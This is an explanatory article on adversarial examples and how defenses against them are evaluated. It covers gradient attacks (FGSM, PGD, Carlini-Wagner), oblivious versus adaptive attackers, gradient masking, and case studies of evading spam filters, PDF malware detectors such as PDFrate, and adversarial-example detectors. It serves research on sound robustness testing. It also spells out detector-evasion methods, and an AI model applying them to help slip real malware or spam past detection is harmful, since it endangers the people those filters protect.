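# Oblivious and Adaptive Attackers and Gradient Masking in the Evaluation of Machine-Learning Defenses

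## How attacks on classifiers use gradients, and what a threat model specifies

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or one of a thousand object names for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier assign the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make image-recognition networks mislabel pictures they had classified correctly. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which change the classifier or filter its inputs to prevent such errors. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most papers proposing a defense soon turn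 out to be wrong.

Many of those defenses had passed their inventors' own tests, but two faults recur in such tests. In some, the simulated attacker is oblivious, which means he attacks the undefended classifier without knowing that a defense is in place. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defense. In other tests, the defense deprives the attack algorithm of useful gradients, an effect called gradient masking, without removing the classifier's errors.

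### Scores, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and computes one raw score (a logit) for every possible label. The label with the highest score wins. Most networks then turn the scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when the correct label gets almost all the probability and large when it gets almost none. Training computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

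Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same algorithm to compute how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The result is the input gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest.

A very small classifier shows how much damage this can do. Let it tell handwritten sevens from threes with a single linear score, $s = w \cdot x + b$, where a positive score means "seven". The image has 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, each between 0 and 1. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and one particular seven scores 0.5, which for a two-label classifier of this kind corresponds to a 62% probability. The attacker may move each pixel by at most 0.1. He darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens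 those with negative weights, so each pixel takes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 off the score:

$$0.5 - 784 \times 0.001 = -0.284$$

The score is now negative and the label flips to "three", though no pixel moved by more than a tenth of the scale. (The sum assumes that no pixel already sits at the end of its range.) The label flips because 784 tiny effects all push the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pixel's change, the score would typically shift by about 0.028, so a shift of 0.5 would be about eighteen standard deviations.

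*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general form of this argument. With $n$ inputs, weights of average size $m$ and a permitted change of $\epsilon$ per input, the score can move by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input does not. The paper's linear classifier for threes and sevens misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

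They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the linear pieces that make up certain networks and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear account is therefore exact for the toy classifier but at best loose for a deep network. Whether or not that account holds, chosen changes do more harm than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues found that a digit classifier still got 51% of images right under random noise that made them hard for people to read, but got none right under adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size.

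### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the toy calculation to any network with a gradient:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The method computes the gradient only once and changes each pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

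One step is crude when the loss surface bends, since the best direction at the original image may be a poor one halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection. If a step moves a pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the algorithm moves it back to the limit. Attackers usually begin from a random point inside the permitted region and may restart several times, keeping the best result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients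 would do much better, but this does not imply that a model is robust where its gradients are unreliable.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fixed the outcome, a target label $t$, and looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it. In the version that measures ordinary Euclidean distance, the attacker minimizes

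$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z$ denotes the raw scores. The second term is a margin loss: the lead that the strongest rival label has over the target. With $\kappa = 0$ it falls to zero as soon as the target draws level, and from then on only distance counts. A larger $\kappa$ demands a clear lead and yields adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone; if it is too large, the search rushes toward the target label and accepts a needlessly big change. A binary search finds the right value.

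Using raw scores is the important design choice because, when a network is very confident, softmax pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that small changes to the image barely change them. For one loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million. With that loss, no single $c$ suits both ends of the path between the two images. Raw scores change almost linearly along the path, so one value of $c$ works throughout.

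### Access, transfer and adversarial training

All three attacks need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker lacks this access and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs, but can still exploit transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They made adversarial images on the first network and scaled up the changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel. These images fooled the second network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

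Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this to build a working attack. They sent synthetic images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, recorded only the labels it returned, and trained a substitute model to imitate it. They then attacked the substitute, whose gradients they could compute. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google had error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. Attacks are usually weaker when transferred, however. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested a single-step attack on an ordinary network using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network's error rate was 69.6% when the attack images were made on the network itself and 43.8% when they were made on a newer network of the same family.

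Attacks also supply the raw material for a defense. In adversarial training the developer attacks the network while training it and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. The result depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem. When the permitted changes were large, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the fast gradient sign method had no resistance to PGD.

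Their PGD-trained network did much better, and its scores also show how far a robustness figure depends on the attack behind it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes, the network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With changes of up to 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, its robust accuracy (the share still correct after the attack) was:

- 86.0% against PGD images transferred from an ordinarily trained copy
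- 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method
- 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps
- 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps

The network and the limit on changes to the input were the same throughout. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack can only lower it. Even so, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among three classes of defense that have proved resilient, though it takes more computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

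### The three parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the conditions under which a defense is claimed to work: what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A robustness figure means little without this information. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

An attacker may want the classifier to make any error (an untargeted attack) or to output one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error of interest may be labeling a malicious program as harmless.

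Capability covers what the attacker may alter, and by how much. For images, this is usually a distortion bound $\epsilon$ and a distance measure. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean distance over all pixels, and $\ell_0$ is the number of pixels changed. The bound alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. In the toy example, the label flips once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.064, so that image is safe at 0.05 but not at 0.1. Past 0.5 the test is meaningless because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, the attacker can then turn every image the same uniform gray. Such bounds are a poor model of real attackers, who seldom care how much they change the pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the bounded test as well defined and useful, because a system that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under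 realistic ones too.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the model, the training data and the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume a white-box attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and the defense. If the defense makes random choices at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not their outcomes. The form of threat models has changed little since. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) assumes an attacker who wants to cause a targeted or untargeted error, can change the input by a bounded amount, cannot interfere with training, and has access to the classifier's parameters, gradients and defense mechanism.

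### Knowing about a defense and using the knowledge

Threat models often conflate what the attacker knows with whether the attack uses that knowledge. Suppose a company blurs every image before its classifier sees it. One attacker has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the blurring. Another knows exactly how the blurring works but can only submit images and read labels. "White-box" and "black-box" describe these attackers badly, because access to the model and awareness of the defense are different kinds of knowledge. A third person, an evaluator who has all the code, runs PGD with its default settings and reports the result, though this attack makes no use of what he knows about the blurring.

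Published definitions blur these distinctions. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, described attackers unaware, partly aware and fully aware of a defense, and paired each with one method of attack. This caused no problem in their paper because they built the tailored attacks themselves, but someone who borrows only the label "perfect knowledge" can skip that work. NIST states that its definition of a white-box attack "encompasses the notion of adaptive attacks", so one term covers both access and adaptation. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), a black-box attacker knows neither the model nor whether any defense is present. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a black-box attacker is also unaware of the defense but may use the classifier's gradients, which most other papers would call white-box access.

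It is safer to classify a test by the attack that someone actually ran. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a study that tries only a fixed perturbation against a fixed defense counts as non-adaptive and cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defense. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack, a ready-made suite that includes two refined versions of PGD and a search that needs no gradients. Such a suite is reasonable for comparing similar networks, but running it unchanged on a new defense is still a non-adaptive test, even though its attacks are strong.

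Gradient masking is a way for a test to fail, not a kind of attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that it may defeat optimization-based attacks without shrinking the space of adversarial changes. For example, if the defender adds a final step to the toy classifier that outputs exactly 1 for a positive score and 0 for a negative one, the output becomes flat almost everywhere. The input gradient is then zero, so the fast gradient sign method changes no pixels and the classifier appears perfectly robust. But the altered seven, with its score of −0.284, is still classified as a three. An evaluator who knows all about the added step will miss that error if he runs the attack straight through it, while an oblivious attacker, who computes his gradient on the undefended classifier, will find it.

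## Attacker knowledge in spam and malware detection, 2004–2014

Spam filters and malware detectors had real opponents long before anyone altered photographs to fool neural networks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work on attacks against machine-learning classifiers to 2004, with spam as the running example. Those early papers made a fixed assumption about what the attacker knew, but by 2014 testers could choose which pieces of knowledge to give the attacker.

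### From full knowledge to knowledge by query

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter used naive Bayes, then the standard method, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the scores. The filter blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets through and loses some amount for each word he changes. His best plan is to bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, unless that loss exceeds the gain. Finding the best set of changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues could solve it to any desired precision with dynamic programming.

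The spammer needs the word scores and the threshold to work out this plan, so Dalvi and colleagues assumed that he has them. They also assumed that he thinks the filter takes no account of him, and the improved filter exploits this mistake. It replaces the ordinary probability of seeing a message $x'$ among spam with

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

where $A(x)$ is the message that the spammer's best plan makes out of $x$. An innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if it is just what a spammer would have produced from some likely piece of spam.

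Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and an improved one on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the improved filter missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

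This spammer has perfect knowledge of the original filter but is oblivious to the defense, so the figure of 93 measures how well the new filter copes with an attack designed for the old one. Dalvi and colleagues went a little further with a repeated game, in which the spammer trains a fresh naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacks that model. The improved filter beat the plain one in every round, but the two sides' strategies never stabilized. The filter learned to associate the words the spammer added in one round with spam, so he dropped them in the next, and the filter then treated them as innocent again. Dalvi and colleagues left finding the best attack on the improved filter to future work.

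Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers don't have the trained model, and asked how hard an attack would be without it. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. He knows the features (the properties of a message that the filter measures) and can submit any message to see whether it is blocked. He must find, in a feasible number of queries, a message that gets through and serves his purposes almost as well as the best one that would. He can do this without reconstructing the whole filter.

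To evade a linear filter with continuous features, the attacker changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the accepted message until the verdict flips. The flip proves that the last feature he changed has nonzero weight. He adjusts that feature until the message sits at the decision boundary, then measures how far each other feature must move to flip the verdict, which gives its relative weight. Finally, he returns to the message he wants to send and changes the one feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes.

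Features that only record whether a word is present don't allow such fine measurement. Deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is then NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Partial knowledge is still enough for the attacker if every change counts equally. He can start from the accepted message and edit it toward the spam he wants to send, keeping each edit that still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that this search ends with a message that differs from that spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes.

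Lowd and Meek tested the search on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with an attacker who could use 23,000 dictionary words. The median successful message needed 23 changed words against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum-entropy filter. More than half the results were within 17% of the optimum. The median number of queries was 261,000 for the first filter and 119,000 for the second. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000. The figures exclude runs in which the attacker found no feature to start from, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. A service that limited queries could have made this attack difficult, but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze and expected that knowledge of spam would greatly reduce the number of queries.

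### A list of what the attacker may know

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, observed that earlier researchers had discussed the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, mostly to suit the application at hand. Their framework has the tester write out a threat model and derive the best attack from it. It divides the attacker's knowledge into five components:

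- the training data
- the set of features
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function, such as a linear one
- the trained parameters, such as the weight of each word
- feedback, such as the labels that the classifier returns for inputs the attacker submits

Dalvi and colleagues' spammer knows the classifier's features, algorithm and parameters, while Lowd and Meek's attacker knows the features and the kind of decision function, and receives feedback from the classifier.

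Biggio, Fumera and Roli wanted designers to simulate attacks before deployment and to assume that little would stay secret. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) concede that such simulations can't cover unknown or changing aspects of an attacker, and expect only that attackers will have to work harder to find new weaknesses.

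In one example, Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained eight linear spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The attacker knew the features, the kind of decision function and the weights. He didn't need the training data or feedback because he had the weights. He went through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, inserting those that made a message look legitimate and disguising those that made it look like spam. After 30 to 50 changes per message, depending on the filter, every spam message in the test got through.

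Later authors divided attacker knowledge into finer levels. Biggio and Roli separate a limited-knowledge attacker who lacks only the training data and parameters from one who doesn't know the learning algorithm either. They also use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who can do little more than query the system, while other authors use it for one who is unaware of a defense. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of an Android malware detector, Demontis, Melis and colleagues defined five levels, from unmodified malware to an attack with perfect knowledge.

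The 2014 list does not include whether the attacker expects a countermeasure, although Dalvi and colleagues' result depended on that. The omission makes sense for spam, where the classifier is the defense and anyone trying to evade it knows it exists. It matters more when someone adds a separate defense to a classifier already in use.

### A gradient attack on malware detectors

In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files. According to Biggio and Roli, the most aggressive attack the pair could devise succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. The detector was a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This SVM was nonlinear, meaning its boundary could curve. Šrndić and Laskov suggested that attackers would struggle to invert such a complex transformation.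 Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited to linear classifiers. The test therefore showed only that the detector resisted an attack that wasn't designed for it.

Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues (2013) attacked nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They assumed that the classifier computes a score $g(x)$ and labels a file malicious when the score is zero or more. The attacker does not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of $g$ shows which features to change.

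Biggio and colleagues defined two attackers. The attacker with perfect knowledge has the features, the type of classifier and the trained model, so he can compute $g$ himself. The attacker with limited knowledge has the features and the type of classifier, but not the trained model or its training data. He collects his own files from the same kind of source, submits them to the target for labels if he can, and trains a substitute model on them (a "surrogate classifier" in their terms). He uses the substitute's score, $\hat g$, in place of $g$.

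Either attacker starts with a malicious file $x^0$ and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \hat g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures how much he has changed and $d_{\max}$ is the most he may change. With perfect knowledge, $\hat g$ is simply $g$. He aims for the lowest score he can reach because the defender could catch files that barely pass by shifting the threshold slightly. He follows the gradient downhill in the same way as PGD, which Biggio and Roli count as a later, independent rediscovery of this method.

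Going straight downhill has a weakness. The training data constrain the score only where there are training examples. In empty regions it can take almost any shape, so the descent may get stuck at a point that still counts as malicious, or reach one where the substitute and the target disagree. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which they called mimicry:

$$\arg\min_x \; \hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{legitimate}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

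The sum runs over $n$ legitimate files $x_i$ that the attacker has collected. The function $k$ decreases with the distance between $x$ and $x_i$, at a rate set by $h$, so the sum estimates how densely legitimate files are packed around $x$. The weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly the search favors dense areas, and at $\lambda = 0$ the term disappears. Mimicry usually takes more changes because the path is less direct. In a demonstration on a handwritten 3, plain descent produced an image that a linear SVM classified as a 7, although it hardly looked like one. With mimicry, the image became a visible blend of the two digits.

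For the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDF files from the public Contagio collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They randomly split the files into equal training and test sets five times. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files, then measured how many malicious files it missed. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a substitute detector on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on.

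When the attacker had perfect knowledge and used no mimicry, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always evaded the linear SVM. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, until it reached the permitted maximum, then moved to the next. Evading nonlinear SVMs took more keywords, but the attack succeeded against them too. An attacker with limited knowledge evaded the detectors almost as often as one with the real model. His knowledge was only mildly restricted, however, since he knew the type of classifier, had the target's own labels, and drew his 100 files from the same collection as the target's training data.

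### Neural networks that only seemed robust

The neural networks in the experiment held up much better than the SVMs against plain gradient descent. Biggio and colleagues explained that a network's score can be nearly flat over large regions, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps without finding a way past the detector. They did not take the result as evidence that the networks were secure.

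The formula for the gradient shows one reason. The network computes a raw score $h$ from its hidden units and squeezes it into the range 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, $g = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. Its gradient with respect to feature $x_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $g(1-g)$ is 0.25 when $g = 0.5$ and 0.0001 when the network gives a file a 99.99% probability of being malicious. Near the decision boundary, a change that lowers $h$ by 1 can move $g$ from about 0.62 to 0.38, but at $g = 0.9999$ the same change moves $g$ only to 0.9997. The algorithm is meant to stop once a step barely improves the score, so it can stop on such a file even while $h$ is still falling steadily. Each hidden unit has a similar sigmoid, which can shrink the gradient further.

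The mimicry term let the stalled attack continue because it doesn't depend on the network's output. Where $g$ is flat, the term still moves the file toward legitimate examples, and the descent on $g$ can take over once the file gets closer to the boundary. With this term, both the perfect- and the limited-knowledge attacker evaded the networks far more often. The first attack had missed malicious files that could fool the networks.

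Researchers later called this gradient masking. The flatness came from an ordinary sigmoid and confident predictions, not from any attempt to hide the gradients. Plain descent failed even when the attacker had perfect knowledge of the network, so the obstacle was his search method. Descending on $h$ instead of $g$ would have removed the factor $g(1-g)$. Carlini and Wagner address the same kind of flatness at the output by using raw scores to attack image classifiers. Biggio and Roli see the limited-knowledge attack as a forerunner of a second remedy, in which the attacker trains a smoother substitute and follows its gradients.

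### Testing a deployed detector

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate, a public website that scored uploaded PDF files, without access to its trained model. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that each voted "malicious" or "benign", and the score was the percentage that voted "malicious". Šrndić and Laskov named their scenarios after what the attacker knows well: the features (F), the training data (T) and the classification algorithm (C). Of the eight possible combinations, they tested the four that include F, because they knew of no way to proceed without the features.

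Even the attacker's knowledge of the features (F) was incomplete. PDFrate used 202 features, of which its inventors had described 135, and Šrndić and Laskov could manipulate 68. They inserted text into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scanned, so the malicious code still worked. Their simpler attack, plain mimicry, copied the feature values of a benign file as far as possible. They tried this with 30 benign files and submitted the version that did best against a local model. They also used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues, including its mimicry term. PDFrate was a random forest, which has no gradient to follow, so they ran this attack on a substitute SVM and relied on the result transferring to PDFrate.

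They started from 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, 97 of which it scored at 100%. The table gives the lowest median score they achieved in each scenario.

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | More effective attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Features | Gradient attack on a substitute SVM | about 33% |
| FC | Features, algorithm | Plain mimicry (the only one tried) | 37% |
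| FT | Features, training data | Gradient attack on a substitute SVM | 29% |
| FTC | Features, training data, algorithm | Plain mimicry (the only one tried) | 28% |

Most of the drop came from knowing the features, and everything else added only about five points. The substitute in scenario F, an SVM trained on files that Šrndić and Laskov had collected separately, classified only 61% of PDFrate's own training files correctly. Attacks made on it still transferred, bringing most files below 50%. This is stronger evidence for the limited-knowledge attack than the 2013 experiment, although it comes from one system, which its inventors had documented well and did not retrain.

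The FC attacker appears to do worse than the F attacker despite knowing more. He could have run the F attacker's gradient attack on an SVM, but Šrndić and Laskov gave him a local random forest, which ruled that attack out. The 37% figure therefore reflects their choice of attack rather than the limit of what his knowledge allows.

Having the real training data also let the attacker predict how PDFrate would score his altered files. In FC, where he lacked that data, his local forest gave the files a median score of about 18%, half of what PDFrate later gave them. In FTC, where he had it, the local estimate was 29% and PDFrate's score was 28%.

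PDFrate's inventors, Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou, also considered an attacker who knows the average and spread of the six most important features among benign files, and who gives his malicious files random values from those ranges. As a defense, they altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way, a method that Šrndić and Laskov called vaccination. The defense worked against that attack in a reconstruction with the ten most important features, but the vaccinated detector's accuracy fell below 10% against the plain mimicry attack from scenario FTC. Vaccinating the detector with mimicry examples restored its resistance to mimicry.

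Smutz and Stavrou had simulated the attack they anticipated by editing feature values directly. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to build real PDF files with matching values, they could modify only five of the ten features, and changing one feature disturbed others, so the attack had little effect. Smutz and Stavrou had assumed that the attacker knew the detector in detail, but they had prepared for only one way of using that knowledge.

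## Attackers unaware, partly aware and fully aware of a defense

By 2017 several groups had turned from making neural networks label adversarial examples correctly to detecting them. They kept the classifier and added a detector that rejected suspicious images, so an attacker could know every weight in the classifier without knowing that the detector existed.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors in 2017 and broke each with an attack designed for it. To run the tests, they had to specify what the attacker knew about the detector.

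### Three levels of awareness

Carlini and Wagner define three attackers for a classifier $F$ with a detector $D$:

- The zero-knowledge attacker makes adversarial examples for $F$ alone and does not know that $D$ is in place. They also call him oblivious.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector protects the classifier and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
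- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the kind of detector and its parameters, and can use them to try to evade $F$ and $D$ together.

They credit this scheme to Biggio and colleagues but add the oblivious attacker. The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, on malware in PDF files, has only two levels, perfect and limited knowledge of the classifier.

"Limited knowledge" also changed its meaning. In 2013 it described an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but lacked the trained classifier. In 2017 it described an attacker who usually had the whole classifier and lacked only the detector. Both attackers use a substitute and rely on transfer. But a defense that resists the 2013 attacker may have benefited from his ignorance of the classifier, whereas any such benefit against the 2017 attacker comes from hiding the detector.

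### Why more knowledge cannot hurt the attacker

An attacker who learns about a defense can ignore what he has learned, so he can still use every attack he could use before. Let $S(a)$ be the share of images on which attack $a$ both fools the classifier and gets past the detector. Let $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the sets of attacks available with zero, limited and perfect knowledge. Each set contains the one before it, so

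$$\max_{a \in A_0} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_1} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_2} S(a)$$

The best achievable success therefore cannot fall as an attacker learns more about the defense. This holds only if all three attackers have the same access to the classifier, distortion bound and computing time.

An attack by Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, shows how one set contains another. They attached a small detector network to an image classifier and attacked both at once. Each step of the attack changes the image by

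$$\alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}})\right]$$

$J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". Raising the first pushes the classifier toward an error, and raising the second makes the detector less likely to flag the image. The informed attacker can choose any $\sigma$ from 0 to 1. At $\sigma = 0$ the detector's loss drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary oblivious attack. On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than chance while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

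An attacker who knows more about a defense can score lower in a test than one who knows less, because the test measures the success of one attack rather than the best possible attack. When this happens, the evaluator has chosen a poor attack for the better-informed attacker. In the PDFrate experiments, for example, an attacker who knew the detector's algorithm did slightly worse than one who did not, because the researchers gave the more knowledgeable attacker a weaker attack.

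Some pairs of attackers cannot be ranked by how much they know. One may know the detector's training data while another knows its architecture, so neither knows everything the other does. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) makes the same point about what a defender knows about an attacker. It records each piece of knowledge as a separate number and notes that the resulting lists are only partially ordered.

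The ordering also implies that the limited-knowledge test is worth running only when the oblivious attack fails and the fully informed one succeeds, as Carlini and Wagner point out. If the oblivious attack succeeds, a partly informed attacker can copy it, and if even the best fully informed attack fails, a partly informed attacker cannot do better. In the remaining case, the test measures how much protection the defender gets from keeping the detector's parameters and training data secret.

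Meng and Chen (2017) tested their defense, MagNet, against attackers who did and did not know its parameters. MagNet passes each image through an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. MagNet's is trained only on ordinary images, so it tends to pull altered images back toward ordinary ones. Separate detectors reject images that are too far from normal. On MNIST, when the attacker did not know the parameters, more than 99% of the adversarial images from nine of ten attacks still got the right label. When the attacker knew them, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the autoencoder every time. Meng and Chen therefore proposed training many autoencoders and picking one at random for use, which raised accuracy against that attack from 0 to 80%.

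Neither the 80% figure nor MagNet's apparent resistance to oblivious attacks held up. Carlini and Wagner soon defeated MagNet in the partly informed setting, using their knowledge that it relied on autoencoders to design transferable examples. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) then showed that MagNet was vulnerable even to an oblivious attacker who measured distortion by the sum of absolute pixel changes. The earlier oblivious test had shown only that certain attacks failed.

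### How the ten detectors were tested

Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Three of the detectors use a second neural network or extra training to recognize adversarial images. Three use principal component analysis, which represents data by its main directions of variation. Two apply other statistical tests, and two blur the image or add randomness and then check whether the classifier's output changes.

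They tested the detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, always with targeted attacks, and followed the three levels of awareness:

1. For the oblivious attacker, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the unprotected classifier and checked whether the detector caught the results.
2. For the perfect-knowledge attacker, they wrote a new loss function that rewards an image for fooling the classifier and the detector together, and minimized it with the same attack.
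3. For the limited-knowledge attacker, they trained a substitute on separate data, attacked it with full access, and tried the results on the real target.

They also recorded the average Euclidean distance between original images and their adversarial versions, because a detector may be useful even if every attack succeeds, as long as it forces the attacker to make much larger changes.

### A detector that stopped only oblivious attacks

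Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new network with an extra label for such examples. A digit classifier thus has eleven labels, the digits 0 to 9 and "adversarial".

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defense for MNIST, using their own strong attack to produce the training examples. When they attacked the original network, the rebuilt network detected 98.5% of the resulting images and correctly classified half of the rest, so an oblivious attacker succeeded less than 1% of the time.

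They then ran the same attack directly on the new network. They needed no special loss, because the margin loss already pushes the target label's score above that of every other label, including the new "adversarial" label. The attack succeeded on every image, and the average distortion rose by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. If the distortion were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, the change per pixel would rise from about 7% to 8% of the brightness range. The network had learned to recognize examples made against its predecessor, but this did not protect it from a direct attack.

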